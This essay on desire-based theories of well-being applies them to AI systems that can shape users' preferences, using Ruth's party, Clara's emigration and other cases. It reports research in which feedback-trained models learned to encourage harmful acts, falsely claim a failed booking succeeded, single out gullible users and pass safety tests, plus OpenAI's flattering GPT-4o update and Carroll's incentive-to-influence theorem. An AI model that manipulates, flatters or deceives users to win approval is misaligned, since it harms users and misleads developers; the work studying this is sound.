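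The rater is also often a paid annotator who will never act on the advice or live with its consequences. Developers usually collect her verdict within minutes, when she has had little chance to learn what would make hindsight valuable. RLHF can therefore rely on verdicts that the system may have shaped, without much of the benefit of hindsight.

An AI model can also win a better rating without changing anyone's desires. It might give the person a false belief, such as that her code works, or tell her what she already wanted to hear. The false belief would count as influence in Carroll and colleagues' model, but it differs from a change in what she wants when the question is whose desires count.

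### Training on simulated thumbs

Training on approval can go wrong, as an experiment on now-outdated models shows. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. They had it talk to other language models simulating users, which rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained it on these ratings, had the new version hold more conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

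There were four kinds of conversation. In the first, users who strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs, asked a therapy chatbot about it, and the model learned to encourage them. In the second, users asked about politics, and the model learned to agree with even extreme views. In the third, a booking tool failed but the user didn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In the fourth, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made the users much more likely to try it.

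The fourth setting comes closest to the final-reward objective. The simulated user acted on the advice, had a good experience, and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, but defend it by noting that the model can learn to pick out susceptible users. In the therapy setting, they wrote background descriptions that made some users seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others independent, and only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when just 2 per cent of users were in that group, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice.

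The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but raised the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before.

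Strictly, the experiment shows only better ratings, because no real person's desires or beliefs were involved. Even if we treat the simulated users as real, few of them acquired new desires. The drug users already wanted drugs and the political users already had their opinions, so the model earned approval by agreeing with them. In the booking case it gave users a false belief. The users who were unsure about smoking did end up doing something new, but mainly because the model withheld information. The experiment does establish that training on approval can teach a model to seek approval by harmful means when some users reward that behaviour. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with more powerful training methods, since they trace it to flaws in the feedback. How far it extends to real users depends on how often they reward such behaviour.

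### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar case from a few months later, involving an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

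Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and introduced fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI couldn't attribute the flattery to the ratings alone.

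OpenAI also relied on users' approval when it decided to release the update. In a trial before launch, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, though none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

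OpenAI's account is evidence of better ratings, at least in the trial. It includes no measurements of what users believed or wanted before and after talking to the model, so it cannot show that the model changed either. It also doesn't show that later verdicts in general are unreliable, because the company had relied on quick ones. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A defender of hindsight could say that OpenAI should have waited longer before asking users what they thought. Waiting would help with users who came to see through the flattery, but not with those the model had persuaded, since they would still be pleased.

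### What flattery does to the people who receive it

Experiments on real people come closer to testing for this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered studies with 1,604 participants in all. In one, participants took the point of view of a user in a hypothetical conflict between people and rated how right that user was and how willing to repair the relationship. In the other, participants discussed a past conflict of their own for eight rounds with an AI model that was either flattering or not, then rated how right they had been and whether they intended to make amends.

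In the hypothetical study, the flattering answers raised ratings of how right the user was by an average of 2.04 points and lowered willingness to repair the relationship by 1.45 points. In the live study, the effects were 1.04 and 0.49 points. The live results are smaller but more informative, because participants were judging their own conflicts rather than guessing how someone else would react. Both studies compared a flattering model with one that did not flatter, so we can't tell from these figures what participants would have thought had they talked to no model, which is the comparison Carroll and colleagues use to define influence. The non-flattering model may have caused part of the difference by persuading people that they had been in the wrong.

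The first measure is a belief about whether one acted rightly. The second is an intention, which is closer to a desire, but the change in belief may be enough to explain the change in intention. A participant who has become convinced that he was right has less reason to apologize, even if he cares about his friend as much as before.

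## The view that each moment is judged by the desires held at that moment

Perhaps Friday's dinner benefits Alice if she wants it while she is eating it, whatever she wanted when she planned it on Monday and even if she regrets it afterwards. Likewise, being healthy next year benefits her if, next year, she wants to be healthy. Philosophers call this view concurrentism. In reply to Brandt, Heathwood offers a version on which a person benefits only when she gets something while wanting it for its own sake.

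Concurrentism gives no special authority to the desires held at the moment of choosing. Ruth's brother books the band while she still wants rock, but she will want easy listening by the time it plays. On this view, he should book an easy listening band, and her forty years of wanting rock give him no reason to choose a rock band instead.

Concurrentism also favours poetry for the man whose desire for pushpin will last only one more day. If he lives for another ten years and his desires are equally strong, poetry fulfils his desire on more than 3,600 days and pushpin on one.

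A concurrentist can also oppose acting on a craving without appealing to what the person would want if she were better informed. Heathwood distinguishes what is good for someone in itself from what is good for her all things considered. A thirsty man who drinks from a polluted river gets what he wants, which is good for him in itself, but he should not drink, because the illness will frustrate many of his later desires. Alice's burgers may be similar. Each one fulfils a desire of strength 8 for twenty minutes, but if a habit of eating them leads to months of poor health, it frustrates a desire of strength 6 throughout that time. The instrumental version of the present-aim theory could not take this later frustration into account.

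Mariqueo-Russell's *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* lists several other attractions of the view. The view fits the idea, often called the resonance requirement, that whatever is good for a person must be something she finds attractive, or would if she were rational and informed. It may also explain why people are sometimes disappointed when they get what they wanted. Concurrentists can suggest that the desire ended just before it was fulfilled, so there was no benefit. But the philosopher William Lauinger argues that people sometimes don't benefit from getting a thing even though they still want it, so this explanation may not cover every case.

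### Desires about other times

Heathwood admits that his notion of concurrence is not perfectly clear. He does not settle whether a present desire about the future or the past can ever be concurrently satisfied, and the answer affects what concurrentism implies about Ruth.

On a strict reading, the desired event has to take place while the person has the desire. When Ruth is thirty, the party is twenty years away, so her desire for rock at the party cannot benefit her then. On a looser reading, the desire is fulfilled at thirty if it is true at that time that there will be rock at the party. But this reading brings back the result Heathwood wanted to avoid. Rock would again beat easy listening by about 240 points to 180, as it did when all the desires of Ruth's life counted.

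A concurrentist therefore needs something close to the strict reading to select easy listening. That reading would give no weight to Alice's Monday wish about Friday, the young Russian's wish about his estates, or the lasting wish of Brandt's couple that they had spent less on their wedding. The couple's regret could still count indirectly, if it made them unhappy in ways they wanted to avoid.

Heathwood doesn't pursue the question because he prefers a different theory, on which a person benefits when she wants something and believes at the same time that she has it or will get it. The benefit equals the strength of the desire, and a frustrated desire counts against her in the same way. Desires about other times cause no difficulty, because the belief and the desire exist together even if the event is decades away. Ruth benefits at thirty from expecting rock at her party, and in the last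 week from expecting easy listening. Her brother should provide easy listening on the day, because that is the best way to ensure she believes she is getting what she then wants.

The difficulty with this theory is that a false belief benefits a person as much as a true one. Suppose an assistant tells a woman it has booked a trip she wants for its own sake, when in fact the booking failed. On this theory, she benefits until she finds out, and if she loses interest in the trip before then, the lie may never harm her. Anyone who thinks she has missed something as soon as the booking fails will want a theory on which her benefit depends on what actually happens.

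Dorsey (2013), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, asks when a fulfilled desire benefits a person. He imagines that in January 2010 he wants to climb Mount Everest in 2012. During 2011 he loses the desire and comes to dread the climb, but in 2012 circumstances force him to make it. If the climb benefits him in 2012, when it happens, then something is good for him at a time when he hates it. Avoiding this kind of benefit was one of the main reasons for adopting a desire theory.

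Concurrentism solves the problem by denying that the climb benefits him at all. Dorsey objects that this makes our many desires about the future irrelevant to how well our lives go, and that it treats distance in time differently from distance in space. Desire theorists commonly accept that events a person never experiences can benefit her. If a father wants his children to succeed because he cares about them, their success can make his life better even if he never learns of it. Dorsey asks why, if a person can benefit from an event she never experiences, the event must happen while she desires it.

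Dorsey concludes that an event benefits a person at each time when she desires it. On this account, the climb in 2012 makes his life better on that January day in 2010. This need not mean that the climb changed the past. A prediction made in 2010 may be true because of what happens in 2012, and how well off he was in 2010 may depend on later events in the same way.

A concurrentist could answer that the two kinds of distance differ in a relevant way. The father still cares about his children while they are succeeding, but nobody wants the climb when it happens. The importance of this difference depends on whether a benefit requires somebody who wants the event when it happens, or only somebody who wants it at some time. Dorsey's account makes the best sense of desires about the future, but it also has a problem in the birthday case. If the benefits of a party can fall in any year in which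 Ruth wants something about it, her years of wanting rock count again, and the totals again make rock the better choice.

### Brief passions and long ambitions

Even if only concurrent desires count, we still need a way to determine how much each one counts. Mariqueo-Russell examines the simplest answer, that the benefit of fulfilling a desire is proportional to the desire's strength when it is fulfilled. He calls this view simple concurrentism and argues that it misjudges desires that are brief or vary in strength.

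Suppose an angry driver has a desire of strength 9 to shout at another motorist, and the desire will be gone in a minute. An author has wanted for ten years to finish her book, with an average strength of 5, but on the morning she finishes it she is tired of it and her desire has fallen to 1. On simple concurrentism, shouting benefits the driver nine times as much as finishing the book benefits the author. Had she finished the evening before, when her desire was still at 5, she would have benefited five times as much.

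One possible defence is that a desire can be stronger or weaker than it feels. Someone who has forgotten that she wants to pay her credit card bill feels no desire to pay it, but it is natural to think she still wants to. Most people want to keep their jobs but rarely feel this desire unless their jobs are at risk. The driver's desire may therefore be weaker than it feels, and the author's stronger. Mariqueo-Russell accepts the distinction but thinks it only makes the problem less common, because some brief desires really are strong and the strength of long-lasting desires does vary.

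A desire can also change in strength while it is being fulfilled, as when someone on a rollercoaster enjoys the start, wants to get off halfway up and is keen again by the end. In earlier work, Heathwood divided such a period into very short intervals, each with its own fulfilled desire of a single strength. Mariqueo-Russell objects that this gives too much weight to desires for activities, such as running a half marathon, and too little to desires for outcomes, such as finishing a book. The run fulfils a desire for two hours, but finishing the book takes only a moment. A concurrentist might reply that the writer still wants to be someone who has written the book, a desire that is fulfilled for years. This is a good reply if being the author of a book is a present state, but if the desire is about a past event, the strict reading excludes it.

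Mariqueo-Russell proposes instead that how much a person gains from a fulfilled desire depends on both its average strength and how long she has it. The author's one tired morning then hardly matters, and the driver's minute of rage counts for much less. He presents this as an improvement to the desire theory, not a reason to abandon it. He leaves open whether a person must still have the desire when what she wanted happens.

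The proposal needs a rule for combining strength and duration. The obvious rule is to multiply them, which gives the author 50 points (strength times years) and the driver almost none. But multiplying also ranked Brandt's bicycle above the lexicon, because the boy had wanted the bicycle for so long. A concurrentist can avoid this result by ignoring desires that the person no longer has. She still has to accept that, of two people who want the same thing equally strongly today, the one who has wanted it longer will gain more from it. Many people would accept this if the thing were a book, but perhaps fewer would accept it if the thing were a sandwich.

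The adjustment reduces an AI system's reward for provoking a short craving and then satisfying it. But it increases the reward for making a desire last, so a system that can influence its user would gain by finding a desire that is easy to satisfy and getting her to keep it.

### Scoring each step by the state of mind at that step

Carroll and colleagues call the AI counterpart of concurrentism the real-time-reward objective. The best policy is the one that maximizes

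E[ R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ].

This objective scores each step by the reward function the person has when the step begins. The argument for it is that a moment should be evaluated by the person who lives through it. It avoids the worst results of scoring everything by the person's initial preferences. If the assistant pushes Derek into poetry, his misery as a poet counts as −10 a step, so the best policy is to leave him alone. The assistant also has no reason to make Charlie anxious about dehydration, because the anxious Charlie's low scores would count.

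The objective in effect adopts the strict reading of concurrence. Natural Bob's reward function R_θ₀ includes his wish never to be shown conspiracy videos, even if he changes, but the sum uses R_θ₀ only for the steps that he begins in his natural state. Once he has changed, that wish has no effect on the score.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. The first video scores −100 because he doesn't want it. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later video scores 100. Doing nothing scores 10 per step while he stays in his natural state. Over H steps, showing a video at every step scores 100 × (H − 2), and doing nothing throughout scores 10 × H.

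| Number of steps | Do nothing | Show videos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9,800 |

If the interaction lasts three or more steps, the best policy is to show videos throughout. Waiting before the first video only reduces the number of steps that score 100, and stopping later would score −100, because Bob, by then a conspiracy theorist, wants more. The exact score for doing nothing hardly matters. If it were 0 instead of 10, the two policies would score the same over two steps, and showing videos would still score higher over three or more.

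### Whether the numbers are to blame

A defender of the objective might say that the example understates natural Bob's objection, and that if he would really hate to become a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first video much lower than −100. But to make doing nothing the best policy, he has to score it below −170 if the system runs for three steps, below −800 if it runs for ten, and below −8,900 if it runs for a hundred. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. If natural Bob may adjust his scores to get the outcome he wants, so may Bob the conspiracy theorist, and each can always respond to the other with a more extreme score.

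Another defence accepts that the system should convert Bob because, if the scores are right, he gets much more of what he wants as a conspiracy theorist. This requires the scores from his two states of mind to be on the same scale. Suppose we divide all the conspiracy theorist's scores by twenty, so that he gives 5 to a video and −5 to doing nothing. He would still choose videos at every step, exactly as before. But the system now gains at most 5 a step by converting Bob, compared with 10 for leaving him alone, so it never converts him. The result therefore depends on a choice of scale that Bob's choices in either state do not reveal. Carroll and colleagues regard such comparisons between a person's selves as contested, and try not to take a side.

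They also construct a case in which the objective favors an action that a person rejects in both of her states of mind. In the first state, she gives a score of 5 to the system doing nothing and 0 to it influencing her. Being influenced puts her in the second state, where she gives 25 to the system doing nothing and 20 to it influencing her. If the system does nothing, she returns to the first state. In both states, she would rather the system did nothing at every step. But over ten steps, doing nothing scores 50, while influencing her at every step except the last scores 185, because she scores both actions higher in the second state. The system therefore influences her for the first nine steps.

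Someone who thinks the second state is better for her may say the system is right and she underrates the change. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect a verdict on which all her states of mind agree. This seems the better answer if her scores represent her preferences about what the system does, because then none of her preferences is better served by influencing her. If the scores measured how good her life feels, the defence of the system would be stronger, but its objective would be closer to a happiness theory than a desire theory.

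### Why a long horizon favours influence

In Bob's case, the system takes a loss once and gains for as long as it continues. Carroll and colleagues prove that this pattern creates an influence incentive throughout a class of cases. In these cases, the person has two possible states of mind, θ₀ at the start and θ₁ after the change, and nothing happens by chance. She moves to θ₁ only if the system takes a particular influencing action in a particular situation that it can reach, and she can't change back afterwards.

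The theorem compares averages over an unlimited future. For a policy π that starts in situation s with state of mind θ, let

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) × (total real-time score over the first h steps).

Let s₀ be the starting situation, and let s′ be the situation immediately after the influencing action. The theorem considers the best average the system could achieve after changing her and the best it could achieve without ever changing her. If some policy π satisfies

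r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where π₀ ranges over all policies that never change her and ε is a positive number, then for every sufficiently long horizon H, all the best policies under the real-time-reward objective influence her.

To prove this, Carroll and colleagues build a policy that takes the shortest route to the situation where influence is possible, takes the influencing action, and from then on does whatever achieves the high average. Because there are finitely many situations and no chance, a system that follows a fixed rule must eventually return to an earlier situation and then repeat the same loop forever, so the long-run averages exist. The steps taken before the change, however badly they score, contribute a fixed total, which has no effect on the long-run average because it is divided by an ever larger number of steps. Once h is large enough, the influencing policy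 leads by more than ε × h over h steps, so no policy without influence can be best.

The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be. Suppose a music service averages 3 points a step from a listener who likes jazz, and would average 3.1 if she came to like pop. Changing her taste takes 200 steps, during which she gives it 0. Changing her taste gives a higher total only if the horizon is longer than 6,200 steps, so a system maximizing that total should leave her taste alone over a shorter period and change it over a longer one, even for this slight advantage.

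The theorem does not cover Bob's case, because he returns to his natural state whenever the system stops. The table shows that the system influences him anyway, since it loses nothing by continuing. Irreversibility matters more in other cases. If a person sometimes recovered by chance and the system had to give up reward each time to win her over again, the repeated losses would lower the long-run average, and any comparison of averages would have to include them. Chance could also make a single attempt fail after the system had given up reward. The theorem also leaves out people who would have changed without any influence, which is probably most people over a long enough period.

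The condition on averages is also a restriction, since it fails when a person would be less satisfied after the change, as with Derek. A system that follows this objective therefore gains from changes that make people easier to please, not from changing people in general.

### Recommender systems trained on clicks

Some designers train recommender systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over many steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that such systems implicitly follow the real-time-reward objective. The reward at each step is usually some form of engagement, such as a click. A user's click on a video on Tuesday reflects her state of mind that day, and what she thought of such videos in January or will think of them next year isn't counted. Adding up the clicks therefore scores each step by her state of mind at that step. The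 same is true when designers train the system on old records, or on simulated users that imitate those records, because the records contain the same kind of click.

The correspondence requires that a click shows how much a person values what she sees. This is doubtful, because people click on headlines they later wish they had ignored. A system trained on clicks can raise its score without giving anyone what she wants for its own sake, so it may lack even the merit a concurrentist would see in the objective. The argument also assumes that a user's history reveals enough about her state of mind for the system to learn how different users will respond.

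Most recommender systems in use when Carroll and colleagues wrote picked whatever they predicted would do best at the next step, without planning ahead in this way. Whether this makes them short-sighted depends on the measure they predict. In 2016, YouTube chose videos by how long they were likely to keep the user watching in that session, which depends on later recommendations as well as the next one. Carroll and colleagues show that if designers repeatedly deploy such a system and retrain it on the recorded results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the same policy as planning for the long-term measure directly. They add that accurate predictions are hard to make, that users and content keep changing, and that real systems filter and reorder their recommendations in ways the argument leaves out.

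Other researchers had already raised this concern. Carroll and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) among those who studied the limitations of objectives like this one and ways to remove the incentive to influence users. A real system may have this incentive and still not find the highest-scoring policies. To learn that converting Bob raises its total score, a system must take a loss of 100 at the first step and then continue long enough to receive the gains. If its training data contain no such sequence, it may never learn to do this. Carroll and colleagues regard it as an open empirical question whether current recommender systems have learned harmful long-term strategies of this kind.

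## Bykvist on preferences that conflict across times and possible lives

Krister Bykvist, a philosopher at Stockholm University, keeps the core of concurrentism but tries to include wishes about other times, which the strict reading leaves out. He has worked on changing preferences since his thesis, *Changing preferences* (1998), in which he looks for a version of preference-utilitarianism that fits our intuitions about such preferences.

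In his thesis, Bykvist argues against ignoring a preference because of when someone has it or because it exists only as a result of what the agent chose to do. He thinks theories that ignore preferences for either reason lack normative appeal and cannot be part of a consequentialist framework, in which the value of outcomes determines what we should do. On this view, anyone who thinks Parfit's old ambition to write poems should count for little needs a reason other than its being past.

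The thesis also distinguishes two accounts of what is valuable when someone gets what she wants. Suppose Ruth wants rock at her party and the band plays it. On the object version, the music is good for her because she wants it. On the satisfaction version, the good thing is the combination of her wanting the music and the band playing it. Bykvist prefers the satisfaction version. If wanting something were enough to make it valuable, Ruth's wanting the music in some merely possible life could make it better in this one. He thinks theories with this consequence give the wrong answers when preferences change.

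### Comparing periods of one life

Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, applies the satisfaction version to a case similar to Nagel's young man. In his youth, a man favours his adventurous life over the quiet old age he expects, but when he is old, he favours the quiet life over the adventures he remembers. In a grid of his attitudes, each row contains the attitudes he has at one time, and each column contains his attitudes towards one time.

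| When he has the attitude | Towards his youth | Towards his old age |
|---|---|---|
| In youth | 4 | 1 |
| In old age | 1 | 2 |

A positive number means that the person favours a period, a negative number that he disfavours it, and zero that he is neutral. To favour something, in the fullest sense, is to feel moved to bring it about, to find the thought of it pleasant and to see it as good. Bykvist compares the periods by the numbers on the diagonal, which show how the person feels about each period while he is living it. His youth scores 4 and his old age 2, so both are good for him and his youth is better. Bykvist calls this constraint diagonalism.

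The verdict stays the same as the man ages, whereas a rule that deferred to his present attitudes would favour his youth when he was young and his old age when he was old. The constraint also fits the resonance requirement, and it works when a child cannot imagine adult life and the adult has forgotten childhood, because it doesn't depend on either one's opinion of the other.

So far this is close to concurrentism, but Bykvist thinks attitudes towards other times also matter. People want things to happen in a certain order, such as a relationship that starts badly and ends well. In another of his examples, a writer finishes her greatest work and immediately falls into a coma in which she has no attitudes. Bykvist thinks that when the book then comes out, as she wanted, its publication adds something to her life. He concludes that fulfilled wishes about other times make a life better as a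 whole without making any particular period better.

Bykvist has a reason for not crediting a period with attitudes that a person has at one time towards another. Suppose a woman rates her unhappy youth at −2 while she is living it, and looks forward to her old age at 2. In old age she rates her life at that time at 4, and looks back on her youth at −4. If we credit each period with all the attitudes she has during it, both come to 0. Her life would then not have improved, although she disliked it when she was young and likes it now. With slightly different numbers, crediting each period with all the attitudes she ever has towards it gives the same odd result.

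Bykvist leaves open how much an attitude towards another time should weigh against an attitude towards the present. He lists considerations that may matter, including how long the person has the attitude, how it arose, how closely connected her earlier and later selves are, and whether what she wants is objectively valuable. None of these is the date itself, so the list is consistent with the argument of his thesis.

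The weight given to attitudes towards other times makes a large difference in the case of Ruth's party, which Bykvist does not discuss. Suppose we multiply strength by years, as before, and give attitudes towards other times a fraction w of the weight of attitudes towards the present. Her years of wanting rock contribute 240w points. Her later preference for easy listening contributes 180w, plus about 0.016 for the single day of the party. Rock scores higher unless w is below about 0.0003. If duration didn't matter, easy listening would score higher at any weight, because Ruth wants it as strongly as she ever wanted rock and has that preference on the day. Bykvist avoids the issue by assuming that all the periods and attitudes in his examples last equally long. His account therefore explains what kind of value an earlier preference can contribute, but not which band Ruth's brother should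 book.

### Better for her, or better off

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues that Bykvist's question about which period is better for someone combines two questions. One is how good the period is for her, and the other is how well off she is during it. Moreno's version of the example uses these numbers:

| When she has the attitude | Towards her youth | Towards her old age |
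|---|---|---|
| In youth | 10 | −5 |
| In old age | −3 | 7 |

Moreno separates the two questions by imagining someone who owns a watch and a ring all her life, and who likes the watch when she is young and the ring when she is old. We can ask how well her possessions suit her in her youth, which means adding up her attitudes at that age, or how good the watch is for her over her whole life, which means adding up her attitudes towards it at every age. We can ask both questions about a period of life, because it is both a time when she has attitudes and an object of them. Adding the rows shows that she is slightly better off in youth, by 5 to 4, while adding the columns shows that her youth is much better for her, by 7 to 2. Neither question can be answered by using the diagonal numbers alone.

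Moreno also explains why the diagonal seems attractive. Suppose a young woman loves grapes and knows she will dislike them when she is old. If we ask her to rate having grapes in old age, she may give a high number, but probably only because she would enjoy them now. She doesn't care whether her older self gets any. In such cases her attitude does not conflict with her older self's, and we can ignore it. But if she does care about what happens when she is old, Moreno sees no reason to leave that concern out when we ask how satisfied her attitudes are in youth.

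Moreno accepts that the woman with the unhappy youth is equally well off in both periods, but adds that her old age is better for her. When she was young, she might have said that the hope of a better future made her life worth living. This is weaker support than it seems, because she has that hope while she is young. Bykvist allows that pleasure in the thought of another time can make someone better off now, provided she cares about having that pleasure. A clearer test is a young woman who wants a good old age but never thinks about it. If she gets one, it is hard to believe that this made her youth go better, although Dorsey's account of the Everest climb implies that it did.

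When they consider a whole life, the two philosophers disagree mainly about weights. Moreno's rows and columns always add up to the same lifetime total, 9 in this example. That total gives full weight to attitudes towards other times, so if we also counted duration, rock would again win at Ruth's party. Moreno adds that the right way to combine the attitudes probably also depends on things like how far a person identifies with her values at other times, which was Pettigrew's concern.

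### Lives that change the person who judges them

Preferences can also differ between the lives a person might lead. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) asks what someone should do when her choice will shape her preferences. He develops the problem with two examples in his paper on well-being. In the career choice, a philosopher can take a teaching job in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and he will prefer whichever career he chooses. In the marriage dilemma, the person will prefer whichever option she does not choose.

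In both examples, the person lacks a fixed standpoint from which to decide. The difficulty also arises for theories that base well-being only partly on desire. Someone who thinks a good life must also be objectively worthwhile, but lets preferences decide between equally worthwhile lives, still has to say which preferences count.

Bykvist uses the grid again, with possible lives in place of periods. Each row lists the attitudes the person would have if she led a particular life. He sets aside conflicts across time by assuming that she keeps the same attitudes throughout each life, and that the lives are equally long. He also assumes that her attitudes concern whole lives and that they are informed, autonomous and consistent.

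Clara's story illustrates a case that Bykvist presents in numbers. She can stay in her home town or emigrate. If she stays, she will be neutral about her life and slightly dislike the idea of living abroad. If she emigrates, she will like her life abroad but like the idea of the life she left even more.

| | Towards staying | Towards emigrating |
|---|---|---|
| Clara if she stays | 0 | −2 |
| Clara if she emigrates | 8 | 6 |

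One plausible principle is that a life is good for someone if and only if she would favour it while leading it. By this principle, emigrating is good for Clara and staying is not, so staying cannot be better for her. Another plausible principle, which Bykvist calls Dominance, is that one life is better for someone than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. Clara would prefer staying in both cases, rating it 0 against −2 for emigrating if she stays, and 8 against 6 if she emigrates, so staying is better for her. Together, the principles imply that staying both is and is not better for Clara. This contradiction does not depend on comparing the strength of her attitudes across the two lives.

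### Repairs that Bykvist rejects

One response is to count only the attitudes Clara would have if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well. Bykvist replies that what a person would want when fully informed still depends on her character, which may differ between possible lives. Some conflicts would disappear, since a bachelor may want to marry only if he would like being married, but ideals are not conditional in this way. One could define ideal desires as those that match what is objectively worth having, but then the desires would make no difference to what is good for a person.

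Another response is that a life is good or bad only relative to one of Clara's possible selves. Neither life is good relative to the Clara who stays, and both are good relative to the Clara who emigrates. These judgements are consistent, but they only restate the grid, so Clara still doesn't know which life is better for her.

A person could instead defer to the preferences they will actually have. If the man choosing between Oxford and Sweden goes to Oxford and becomes a philosopher, the philosopher's life is better for him. If he goes to Sweden and becomes a fiddler, the fiddler's life is better. He would then have to know what he will choose before he could work out what he should choose, and by that point he would have nothing left to deliberate about. Bykvist (2018) points out in *Jagträd och välfärd* that in the marriage dilemma, a person who followed this rule would act wrongly whatever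 she did. Letting the preferences people have in our world settle the value of every possible life would judge the fiddler by the tastes of a philosopher he never became, and would lose much of the appeal of basing well-being on a person's own attitudes.

Economists might prefer to give up judgements that a life is good or bad and rely only on stable comparisons. Clara should then stay, because she would prefer it either way. Bykvist objects with a case in which someone would rate two lives at −20 each if she led the first and at 20 each if she led the second. She would be indifferent between them in either case, so this view implies that they are equally good, although she would hate living the first and love living the second.

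Dominance can also produce a circle. Suppose someone could be a teacher, a nurse or a pilot, and would rank the lives as follows:

| If she became | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher | Pilot | Teacher | Nurse |
| A nurse | Teacher | Nurse | Pilot |
| A pilot | Nurse | Pilot | Teacher |

Suppose a woman can become a teacher, a nurse or a pilot. According to Dominance, one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. She would prefer teaching to nursing as either a teacher or a nurse, nursing to flying as either a nurse or a pilot, and flying to teaching as either a pilot or a teacher. Her preferences are consistent within each life, but Dominance ranks each life above one alternative and below the other, so none is best.

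Adding up each column judges a life by the attitudes of all the selves she might have been. Suppose Clara would rate staying at 0 and emigrating at 20, whichever she did. Emigrating is clearly better. Add a third possible life, as a sailor, in which she would rate staying at 50 and emigrating at 5. Staying now scores higher, 50 to 45, because of the attitudes of a sailor she will never become if she chooses either of the other two lives. Bykvist sees no reason why the sailor's attitudes should affect the comparison. Adding columns also makes the hated life and the loved life equally good, since both columns total 0.

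### Regret

Adding up rows would judge each life by all the attitudes a person has while leading it, including those towards lives she did not choose. The most appealing reason to do this is regret. Bykvist reports that the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, who responded to the 2006 article in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'* (2007), defends the importance of regret with the example of someone who is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets never having written a book that expressed his best ideas.

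Suppose a person would rate each of two lives at 10 while leading it, but while leading one she would rate the other at 15. Bykvist shows that using her regret to break the tie, which seems natural, can also produce a circular ranking when there are three lives. If we instead compare each life with its best alternative, her regret may be the same in all three and leave the tie unbroken.

Regret can also count for too much. Clara would again rate staying at 0 and emigrating at 20 in either life. She would also rate some blissful third life at 100, but only if she emigrated. Suppose we subtract from the value of each life how far it falls short of the alternative she would rate highest while living it. Staying then scores −20 and emigrating scores −60. Clara would count as badly off in a life she loves because she could imagine a better one, even if she could never have had it.

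Bykvist's main reply to McKerlie is that the grid already includes regret. It records how a person feels about his whole life, so the man who never wrote his book has to judge his career together with his regret about it. If the regret makes him like his life less, his score is lower. McKerlie also suggests that unfulfilled preferences might be bad in themselves, whether or not the person feels regret. Bykvist answers that "the absence of a good does not make a bad", and that even the life someone likes best leaves other lives she favours unlived.

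The reply works only if people have a single attitude towards their lives that takes everything into account, as the model assumes. If the man forms no such overall attitude, one has to weigh his regret against his satisfaction, and the grid provides no way to do that.

### The diagonal answer

Bykvist keeps the principle that a life is good for a person if she would favour it while leading it, and gives up Dominance. To compare two lives, he compares how much she would favour each one if she led it. If u_ij is the attitude of the self who leads life i towards life j, then

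life i is better for her than life j if and only if u_ii > u_jj.

Clara should emigrate, because she would rate her life abroad at 6 and her life at home at 0. Each possible self's preferences count only for the life she would lead. Bykvist notes that Bricker had already suggested something similar, without using this distinction between favouring, disfavouring and neutrality.

The 2018 article applies the rule to a version of the marriage dilemma. If the person married, she would rate marriage at 10 and single life at 15. If she stayed single, she would rate marriage at −5 and single life at −10. Bykvist concludes that marriage is better for her, since she would like being married and dislike being single. While married, she would think that single life would have been better, but she would be wrong about how she would have felt living it.

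The rule requires measuring how strong a person's preferences are when she would like both lives, but not when she would like one and dislike the other. Bykvist thinks comparisons of strength are common, since people say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He proposes comparing how strongly each self prefers her life to something she is neutral about. This still requires comparing the strength of preferences across possible selves, but so does any way of weighing the conflicting preferences of different selves.

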